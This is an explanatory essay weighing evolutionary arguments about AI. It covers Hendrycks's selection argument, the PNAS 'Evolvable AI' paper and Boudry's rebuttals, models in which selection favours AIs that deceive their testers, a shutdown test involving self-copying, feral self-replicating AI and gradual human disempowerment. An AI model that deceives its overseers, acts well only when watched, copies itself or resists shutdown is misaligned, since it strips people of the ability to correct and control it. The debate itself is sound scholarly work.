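Hendrycks suggests using a simulated "moral parliament" to avoid tying an AI to a single moral theory. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarians, who want to maximise welfare, held 40 per cent of the seats, they might want to replace humans with happier beings. Kantians, with 30 per cent, would forbid killing humans but care less about whether people live well. The two could agree to keep humans alive and make them as happy as possible, which would be better for us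 than following either theory alone.

Giving an AI good objectives doesn't rule out the possibility that it will behave well only while someone is watching. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that cut their emissions during official tests but not on the road. Hendrycks therefore wants safeguards inside the AI as well, including a kind of artificial conscience and tools for inspecting its plans. An honesty requirement would help, but he warns that selection could favour AIs that sincerely believe flattering falsehoods about themselves. People deceive themselves in this way too; in one survey, 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

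He also proposes institutions, both human regulators and coalitions of AIs that would act against cheats. None of these measures is reliable alone, so he recommends stacking them like slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. If three independent checks each catch 90 per cent of dangerous systems, only 1 in 1,000 gets through. But an AI that is good at deceiving people might fool all three for the same reason, and if such AIs are the ones that survive to be copied, selection will tend to make the checks fail together.

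### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They ask when AI systems would become able to evolve in Darwin's sense, and what would probably follow. They distinguish two situations that Hendrycks tends to treat as one.

In the breeder scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and favours whichever systems spread best. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in such an environment "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even among very simple programs. The parasites that appeared in Thomas Ray's Tierra are an example.

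AI systems could evolve in ways that harm human interests without being highly intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals although it has no mind. Malice isn't necessary either. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts the paper's example of cyanobacteria, whose photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. Because AI systems and humans use the same resources, an AI that copies itself efficiently would eventually take some that we need.

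The breeder scenario is safer, but it has its own weakness. Farmers select for traits such as coat colour or milk yield, which don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. The PNAS paper warns that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control", in a passage that the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Others also act as breeders. A developer may prefer docile models, but the platforms that use them may favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may favour whatever gets past a filter. Boudry replies that these are all still human choices, much like those of dog breeders.

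### Acquired traits and borrowed parts

Lamarckian inheritance, named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the passing on of characteristics that a parent acquires during its life. It plays little part in the standard account of evolution. A blacksmith's children, for example, don't inherit the muscles built at the anvil. In AI, however, this kind of inheritance is routine. A developer can write what a model has learned in use back into its weights (the numbers that store its abilities), and every later copy will have it. *Instrumental succession* (2026) finds something similar in how language models first learn, because turns of phrase that people pick up and use often become part of the model's structure.

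AIs could also borrow code that already works. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, so they don't need a lucky mutation of their own. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could go further by predicting what it needs to survive and copy itself, then finding code that provides it. The Brighter Side of News reports that the paper also compares this to cancer, which takes over growth programs the body already has.

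Changes of this kind belong to the last term in Price's equation, which in animals consists largely of blind mutation. Harris's model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) centres on AIs that instead design their descendants deliberately. This could make evolution much faster, but not necessarily more selfish. A developer who can write a useful skill into every copy can write in a safety fix the same way. The danger is that evolution could also move faster towards the wrong target. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which compares Darwinian, Lamarckian and self-directed evolution in a single model, concludes that more capable systems may arrive sooner at whatever a mistaken objective rewards, without correcting the mistake.

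### Control that breeds resistance

If people lose control of a self-copying AI, trying to remove it could make the surviving copies harder to remove. Antibiotics have this effect on bacteria. Suppose one bacterium in a million is immune to a treatment that kills 99 per cent of the rest. Each treatment raises the ratio of immune to ordinary bacteria a hundredfold, and the population then grows back. After three treatments about half the population is immune, and after four about 99 per cent is.

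The PNAS paper predicts the same for AI. Any imperfect method of control will select most strongly for the ability to evade it. This would also apply to a laboratory that discarded every model it caught lying and built the next generation from the rest, if some of the remaining models were just better at lying.

But imperfect control sometimes works. Smallpox vaccination wiped out the virus without protecting everyone, because it brought the average number of new infections per case below one before a resistant strain could spread. The antibiotic comparison assumes that resistant variants already exist, or soon will, and have room to grow back. An AI that needed expensive hardware might not have that room. One that could run on ordinary computers and redesign itself, instead of waiting for a mutation, would be more like the bacteria.

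Müller and colleagues therefore want to restrict replication, treat variants of a model as though they were genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. In practice, this would include requiring human approval before an AI could set up a copy of itself and recording where each modification came from. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states the central demand more strictly, calling for human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to achieve for models whose weights are already public, since anyone with suitable hardware can copy them. Regulators would also need to know when to step in. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeding and an ecosystem will be difficult to govern until someone turns it into measurable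 thresholds.

### Would this be a major transition?

The paper's largest claim is that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced this idea in 1995 to describe shifts in how living things store and transmit information. In many of these shifts, things that once reproduced independently become able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The complex cell, from which all animals and plants descend, is an example. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, it most likely began when at least one bacterium joined with a host from another group of microbes, the archaea. Both partners' ancestors had lived and reproduced independently. The bacterium's descendants are now the mitochondria that power our cells, and they can't reproduce outside them.

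AI plainly fits one half of this idea, because model weights are a new way of storing and passing on information. It is less clear that AI has produced a new kind of individual, which *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* treats as a separate matter. The PNAS paper points to teams of agents that act as larger units. But an operator can take an agent out of its team, copy it and run it alone, which nobody can do with a mitochondrion. Biologists have made a similar objection to the 1995 list, which counted human language as a major transition although people who talk to each other can still have children separately.

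The authors admit that AI has not yet crossed two thresholds. Humans still maintain the machines, and the rules under which companies deploy AI still limit open-ended evolution. Whether AI crosses these thresholds matters more to humanity than whether biologists call the result a major transition, because evolution can displace a species without a major transition, as it has displaced most species that ever lived.

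### How close the danger is

Hendrycks holds that market competition is already the dangerous kind of selection, although he expects its worst effects later, when AIs become more capable. The PNAS paper argues that truly Darwinian evolution of AI is approaching. According to the paper, some current techniques, such as the self-improving Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving towards an ecosystem, but these experiments still run in closed environments under human supervision. A company choosing between two models would therefore be an early case of the problem in Hendrycks's view, but a case of breeding in the PNAS paper's account.

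In July 2026 Boudry objected in PNAS that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cited Hendrycks to support their view that breeding AI can go wrong too. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare disasters. For example, if an AI completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that would still allow up to about 300 failures daily.

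Müller and colleagues also point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, but think it could lead to an ecosystem. They appeal to the precautionary principle, and say that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. This goes further than the Rio Declaration they quote, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Requiring approval before an AI copies itself could easily meet that standard. Absolute control over all copying would cost far more and would need stronger evidence.

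### Does selection make AIs selfish towards humans?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that, because people select among varied AIs, the AIs that win will be selfish towards people. This is partly because Hendrycks uses "selfish" so broadly. He says that an AI which automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly, whatever it intends. By that standard, a pocket calculator that replaced clerks was selfish too. Such a broad definition makes it easy to show that selfish AIs will spread, but much harder to conclude that they will deceive their owners or seize power.

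The comparison with lions also leaves out buyers, who usually choose between AI systems and will avoid one that obviously works against them. No one chooses which lions breed, so a trait can spread among them however much it harms others. In Price's equation, the covariance between selfishness and success could be positive or negative for AI, depending on what buyers reward and what they can detect.

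Hendrycks has two good replies. Buyers can reward only what they notice, so where quality is hard to check, selection may favour AIs that merely look good. Buyers also may not care about harm to other people, so an AI could be loyal to its owner and terrible for everyone else. The Volkswagen case involved both problems, since regulators failed to notice the extra pollution and other people breathed in much of it.

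Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what different markets would select for. Each run began with 20 agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rules or learned how well it had done, so none could plan to exploit the rules.

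In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so they had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, agents lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. A third group had no money and lost two random agents each round.

| What the market charged for | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
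|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Nothing (random removal) | 38% | 67% | 310 to 383 |

The drift in the third group was not statistically significant, but the final accuracy of both markets was well away from that group's. The market that charged for tokens produced instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of its ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

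Nobody had rewarded wrong answers. They spread because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so the agents that wrote least also made the most mistakes. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold gave the general rule for such side effects in 1983. If selection acts on one trait, another trait that it ignores will change by

Δ*ȳ* = *Gβ*

where *β* is how steeply success rises with the first trait, and *G* is how closely heritable differences in the two traits go together. Here *G* was positive, because agents that wrote more were right more often, and *β* was negative, because writing cost money. So accuracy fell.

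Pilgrim and colleagues say that these cheap and useless agents behaved like the selfish AIs Hendrycks describes, and they did in that they kept collecting payment for worthless work. But the same kind of selection, acting on the same model, made the agents under the other rule very good at their job. The difference was that the other rule charged agents for being wrong. The experiment supports Hendrycks's worry about markets where nobody checks the work, but it counts against the idea that competition makes AIs selfish whatever the market rewards.

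The PNAS paper would need to show that breeding AIs for intelligence also makes them harder to control. This will happen if intelligence and resistance to control go together strongly enough, and if developers don't select for obedience at the same time. Skill at deceiving people probably grows with general ability, but willingness to use that skill against one's owners is a different trait, and owners who detect it have strong reason to remove it.

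Giving bad answers is also far from taking over. An AI that depends on people for its computers and its copies has to satisfy somebody, even if that person is careless or a criminal. Harmful traits can still spread, but each must either please the people who control the copying or escape their notice. An AI that could obtain computers and copy itself without anyone's consent would not face that limit, and its position would be much the same as that of the lions.

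## The view that AI is bred by humans and need not turn on them

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI is in the same position as dogs. Unlike lions, dogs have long been bred by people, and most are gentle with their owners. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's claim that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, so they don't think we can tell from the conditions whether AI will be selfish.

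### Darwinian spaces

Lewontin's conditions do not specify where new variants come from or who or what picks the ones that reproduce. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in an abstract "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures one way of resembling the textbook cases. One dimension is how accurately traits pass from parent to offspring. Another is whether small changes in an organism usually make only small differences to its success, which lets a population improve step by step. A third is how far success depends on an organism's own features rather than on luck. An empire that grows but does not quite reproduce is a marginal case. So are most computer viruses, because they copy themselves but have no source of new variants.

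Boudry and Friederich find that AI differs greatly from textbook cases of evolution. AI companies borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix, and developers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. These differences alone offer little reassurance, since bacteria borrow genes freely and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

The argument depends on foresight, which a designer can use to choose which variants to try and which to keep. The second choice matters more. Some plant breeders use radiation to cause random mutations, but they can still get the crops they want because they decide which plants to keep.

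In natural selection, a trait generally spreads by helping its bearer or its bearer's relatives reproduce. An instinct to stay alive and gather resources does that in almost any environment. A breeder can select for other traits, even ones that go against the animal's interests. "Man selects only for his own good", Darwin wrote. Selection guided by foresight is less Darwinian because a trait can spread simply by suiting whoever is selecting.

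### The comparison with dogs

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI undergoes selection, but then relies on what blind selection does to wild animals to conclude that AI will be selfish. Dogs undergo selection in the broad sense, since they differ in temperament, pass some of it on to their puppies, and get more or fewer chances to breed because of it. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding.

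On this view, a population is domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. By this standard most house cats are only partly domesticated, since they choose their own mates. AI has been domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. But domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

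Some biologists define domestication differently. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose through a wider range of interactions than human control. Boudry and Friederich could drop the word "domestication" and speak only of who controls copying. But the history of domestication would then be weaker evidence for them, because an animal that became tame without a breeder is no evidence of what breeders can achieve.

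### Competition between breeders

The breeders of AI are mostly rival companies, and competition might make them careless. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics had predicted that rival operators would cut corners.

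The philosophers Boudry and Friederich admit that AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear power. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI could go wrong in ways nobody has listed. Developers also don't fully understand how their systems work. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders used to have a similar lack of understanding. Farmers knew nothing about DNA, and their potatoes sometimes turned out poisonous, but their selection still wasn't blind.

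The comparison with flying is weaker than the one with potatoes. Everyone hears about a plane crash, and the airline pays for it, but the harm an AI does could go unnoticed or fall on other people, as the harm from Volkswagen's emissions did.

### What the breeder can't see

An intelligent AI might realise that its makers are selecting for docility and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that natural selection could produce selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations without the designers noticing and breeding it out.

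The first reply succeeds against Hendrycks, but AI could still become selfish for other reasons. One possible source is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich set that idea aside, so their paper rules out at most one route to dangerous AI.

The second reply depends on what breeders can measure. Harris built his model on much the same assumption as the two philosophers, that humans control which AIs reproduce. Each program designs possible successors, and people decide how much computing power its descendants get. This allocation is the program's fitness, so people control fitness but not the designs.

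Even so, breeders don't necessarily get more of what they reward. A lineage's long-run size depends on the product of its average fitness in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The lineages are the same size after two generations, but after ten, B's is 256 times as large (2¹⁰ against 4). Over time, selection favors the ability to design successors that people will keep rewarding.

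Harris then supposes that people's judgement of an AI is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at deceiving them. An AI with 6 points of usefulness and 3 of deception would be chosen over an honest one with 8 points of usefulness. Selection therefore favours deception even though people never lose control of the copying. This is a serious problem for the comparison with dogs, because breeders can reliably select for the traits they want only if they can judge those traits accurately.

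Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on a well-defined task rather than by human opinion. That could work for code, which can be checked with tests, but it would be much harder for honesty or docility, the traits that Boudry and Friederich need breeders to select for. Harris's model also doesn't let AIs adjust their designs to people's behaviour, so it leaves out the more cunning forms of deception.

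### Intelligence without a survival instinct

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected the fear of power-hungry machines before Hendrycks made an evolutionary argument for it. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't determine them. It says animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, whereas AI didn't need to evolve. It adds that orangutans are among the cleverest animals, yet the females don't seek dominance, and that the people who pursue power are rarely the smartest.

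These examples show that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that AI will lack one. Hendrycks also denies the premise that AI escapes natural selection. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) defends a version of that premise by examining what selection acts on in machine learning.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on a task. Researchers also keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures that reliably give useful results. Neither process rewards a system for staying in existence. Even a bad intermediate version of a model provides information about how to improve it, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations. There may also be no lasting individual to preserve, since one AI product can run dozens of models for brief tasks. Copies of a deployed system can share what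 they learn, so the knowledge can persist even if a particular copy does not.

Whole AI systems also face selection, because developers withdraw models and customers abandon them. Drexler accepts that people choose among systems, and says they choose for usefulness, as breeders of domestic animals do. So his argument supports the comparison with dogs but doesn't show that AI escapes selection entirely.

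He also lists ways AI could come to act as if it wanted to survive. It could imitate the people whose writing it learned from, or pick up such behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for getting results. A worse possibility, he adds, is economic pressure on companies and their AI. He thinks developers and regulators can deal with all of these because each depends on particular choices. He worries most about AI that harms people by giving them what they seem to want, as social media feeds have.

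Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the opposite view. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test he had cited as a sign that AIs "want to survive like we do". Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then gave it an email saying the company no longer had that aim and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The chatbot also learned how it might copy itself to another server. Any attempt to escape could have been obedience to its orders, so the test is poor evidence of a wish to survive. But Hinton also told the magazine that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals would see that it needed to survive. If he is right, even a harmless order could lead such an agent to try to survive, as an instinct would.

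Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to systems that act on long-term goals, not to those that only reason about them. He thinks even very large projects can do without such systems if some models propose plans, people choose among them, and other models carry out limited tasks. The arrangement seems workable, but customers who want an agent to finish a long job unsupervised may not adopt it.

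### Many breeders, or an ecology?

Boudry's PNAS commentary of July 2026, *Domesticated, not feral*, condensed his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He answered the reply to it in a rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?* Both sides agreed from the start that breeding differs from blind evolution, and that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous.

Müller and colleagues had objected in their original paper that the domestication argument assumes central control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter the model and pass it on, which they thought looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answered that nobody centrally controlled the breeding of medieval crops and dogs either. Thousands of people made their own choices, often unconsciously, and produced many different breeds. He thinks this variety of purposes makes it less likely that AIs will all become power-seeking.

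Boudry is right that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind. But having many breeders protects us only if their purposes differ. If most platforms want AI that holds people's attention, thousands of separate decisions will all select for that trait. Müller and colleagues asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry compares such products to cigarettes and blames companies seeking profit, not selfish plants or programs. He may be right, but addictive AI would do just as much harm whoever is to blame.

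The two sides also disagree about whether the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, is a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of having successors depends largely on its scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose. He has the better case here, because the agents can't set their own test. The PNAS reply didn't return to the question of many breeders, so it remains open.

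### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Boudry offers the chess computer as a counterexample to Müller and colleagues' warning that breeding AI for intelligence could weaken human control. Over decades, programmers have improved chess programs far beyond the level of any grandmaster, and the programs are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

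Chess programs are a poor guide to future AI. *The Selfish Machine?* itself says that they have no conception of what they are or how people trained them, and that developers will have strong incentives to build AI that does. Drexler also lists sources of survival-seeking behaviour that Boudry's two options leave out, such as imitating humans. An AI could therefore become harder to control without evolving in the wild, though this doesn't show that it will.

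Müller and colleagues warned in their reply that breeders could miss rare disasters, and pointed to a trade-off between making an AI useful and keeping it controllable. In the rejoinder, Boudry conceded that we will probably see only how AI behaves, not what goes on inside it, and that this is "not without risk". He noted that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years. But an AI, unlike a puppy, might work out what its breeders are looking for and behave accordingly only until it is released.

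### Whose interest would deception serve?

The original PNAS paper claimed that AI models are already skilled at deceiving people. Boudry replied that the models mostly continue stories. A model given text about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will write declarations of undying love when given a romance.

The PNAS authors answered that deception gives an AI leverage over humans, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. An AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including copying itself with variations, which could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

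Boudry's rejoinder uses the biological sense of deception, in which a deceiver gains something at another's expense. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is fooling anyone, but the markings help its genes spread. Boudry thinks a deployed language model has no comparable interest, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He says its "goals" are narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the fixed drives of an animal with a sense of itself.

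This may be true of a single copy, but it is less convincing for a lineage of models. Boudry said earlier that companies retrain models that seem deceptive and select against the behaviour in later versions. If so, a model's success at deceiving its testers does affect what its successors are like. Rice farmers unintentionally selected for deception in a similar way when they pulled up the weeds they recognised, which favoured a kind of barnyard grass that looks like young rice. Boudry could fairly answer that farmers never controlled the weed's seeds, whereas companies control every copy of a model they keep private. He is also right that nobody has yet shown deceptive models outcompeting honest ones over many generations.

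An AI's false answer could harm people whether or not it served the AI. Boudry accepts that the mere appearance of deception can be "worrying enough". The remaining dispute is whether a model would consistently deceive people to get something it wanted.

### If AI went feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that feral AI would be dangerous. If AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry now thinks it plausible that some AI will go feral, by accident or through malice, and agrees that it would be very hard to eradicate.

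Domestication might offer a little protection. It often leaves organisms less able to live in the wild, although *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that some have thrived there. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might also start out docile, but only until selection began to favour other behaviour.

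Boudry expects a stalemate like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and they have always caught up long before it reached every computer. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. Early humans drove many large animals to extinction, but those animals had no clever allies, whereas we would have domesticated AI working for us against feral AI. In his view, feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond.

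The record of computer viruses is less reassuring than it sounds because, by Boudry and Friederich's own account, most viruses have no source of new variants. Some rewrite their code to disguise themselves, but people still have to invent most of the new tricks, so the stalemate has largely been between hackers and defenders. Parasites usually don't wipe out their host species because they need hosts to live in, but an AI that could maintain its own machines would not need us. Parasites also sometimes do more harm than Boudry suggests when they meet new hosts. Biologists blame a fungus spread by trade for the loss of dozens of frog species. Boudry's hope also depends on the best AIs staying loyal, which the argument about domestication was supposed to establish.

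### How close, and how much caution?

The PNAS paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where doctors first reported covid-19. Boudry objected that wild animals' viruses had evolved over hundreds of millions of years before one of them caused the pandemic, whereas humans have controlled AI for its whole history. The authors conceded the difference and said that AI may be only at the first steps. They explained that their point was that people already knew the routes by which such a virus could reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly.

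Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes, since many experts expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He thought it would be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble. But that difficulty is a reason to restrict self-copying AI in general.

He also rejects the paper's appeal to the precautionary principle, because the principle tends to ignore the harm of going without a technology. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although covid caused far more clots than the vaccine. He allows that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe could justify a stricter rule, and he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. But he denies that current methods of building AI are bringing feral AI close, whereas Müller and colleagues want regulators to act immediately.

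## The view that humans could be subordinated without any hostile machine

Boudry and Friederich expect AI to stay tame as long as people control which systems get copied. But tame AI could still leave most people powerless if the firms and governments that own it had little reason to care what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence step by step, without any AI seeking power, as institutions stop depending on human labour and consent.

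Laws and elections help keep institutions serving people's interests, and so does the institutions' dependence on people. Employers need workers, treasuries need taxpayers, armies need soldiers and publishers need readers. If AI filled those roles, only laws and elections would be left to protect people's interests. Nobody would need to force this change on anyone. A firm that replaces its accountants with cheaper software and a lonely person who prefers a chatbot to a night out are both choosing freely.

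### Three systems that have needed people

Most people influence the economy through the money they spend, and they earn most of that money by working. Workers can also strike, quit, or report a dangerous practice. Earlier machines took over some tasks but left others that people did better. AI that outdid people at nearly everything would leave few such tasks, so people would earn less and their spending would have less influence on what firms make. Managers would also hand decisions to AI under the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes, leaving fewer people in a position to object. Firms could then shift production towards whatever other automated firms were buying.

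States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. A ruler who impoverishes the population loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. The tsar fell in 1917 after troops in Petrograd joined the protesters. Automated police would not change sides that way. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to draft laws, interpret them and run the offices that apply them, until politicians are approving decisions they can't really assess.

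Culture has had a different safeguard. Beliefs and customs need living people to pass them on, so those that ruin their followers tend to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have dwindled to a handful of members. If AIs produced most of the news, songs and conversation, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson criticises most of the paper but thinks this is a great point.

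He answered that people would still choose what to read and watch, and would copy those who were visibly flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can shape those choices. A reader in the same discussion compared this to French aristocrats who read Voltaire, although he was hostile to them, because nobody on their own side was as witty. Wit was scarce then, but the reader was hopeful that AI could make it so cheap that people promoting human interests with 1 per cent of the funding might produce material as engaging as everyone else's.

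### A state that no longer lives on wages

Losses in one system can weaken the others. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and all other income at 20 per cent. AI then triples its national income while halving its wages.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from other income | 80 | 540 |
| Total revenue | 260 | 630 |
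| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government is far richer and could spend the money on its citizens, but it no longer needs them to be healthy, educated or content to collect it. If most of the other income comes from AI firms, their bargaining power grows. If a fifth of that income moved abroad, the treasury would lose 108, more than it collects from all the country's workers combined. Ministers therefore have good reason to offer the firms land, electricity and lighter rules. The firms can spend part of their profits on lobbying and on AI-made media that present these changes as progress. Voters who accept that message will demand fewer limits on automation, so wages will fall further.

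People normally use one system to correct another, for instance by voting for labour laws when the market treats them badly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this would fail because all three systems would be drifting away from human interests. Davidson asked why systems that now serve people wouldn't instead reinforce one another in people's favour. They might, since feedback can amplify a push in either direction. The argument for pessimism is that AI first pushes down wages, which support the other two systems.

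Some governments already depend more on oil than on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI output, uses these oil states to argue that governments neglect citizens whose work they don't need. It wrongly says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, so these countries are better evidence for comfortable subordination than for destitution. Norway shows that even subordination isn't inevitable. As *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out, it is a democracy that invests its oil profits in a public fund, although it was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay tax.

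### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had told a similar story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, companies buy software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin trading mainly with one another, and their human employees leave with generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions. Courts see no harm, because consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices.

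Board members begin to wonder whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everyone knows that the companies aren't serving humanity, people depend on them too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up or ruin things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and governments demand proper reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. The ending is the same each time. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic because it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different moments, and if one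 wanders off, the rest carry on. Fixing or shutting down a single AI company would therefore achieve little, so Critch wants to make the competition less fierce.

The early steps are easy to believe, since firms do copy cheaper methods, but the last ones need more support. A reader of one of Kulveit's later essays asked why companies would end up doing things catastrophic for their own shareholders, who also need oxygen. Competition also doesn't always lower standards, and Critch himself cites work on races to the middle and to the top. His account holds only if the pressure to produce is stronger than the fear of death among owners, voters and officials, and he doesn't show that it would be.

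### What workers' share of income can and can't show

If AI is replacing workers, their share of income should fall, and it has. Pay and benefits came to 52.8 per cent of US business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

Well over half of the decline since 2000 in US workers' share of national income came before chatbots. The share was 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs overseas, and lists AI only as a potential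 recent cause.

Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 150 while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, total pay rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that labour's share is above the level at which wages would be highest in all twelve industrial economies it examined. However, it assumes competitive markets, so its estimate is less reassuring if the share is falling because large firms have gained power over prices and pay. Daily Sabah reported that real weekly earnings in the United States hardly changed in the first half of 2026.

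Much of the income that does not go to workers goes to people who own capital, not to machines. The figures show income moving from workers to owners, which would be an early step in gradual disempowerment but could also be an ordinary shift of wealth.

A sudden acceleration in the decline of labour's share would be stronger evidence. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts the past decline at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. As an illustration rather than a forecast, it also models private-sector automation that would lower labour's share in the European Union by 8 to almost 10 points. At the past rate, a fall that large would take 40 to 100 years. The US share fell by 0.9 points in a single quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures vary too much to establish a new trend.

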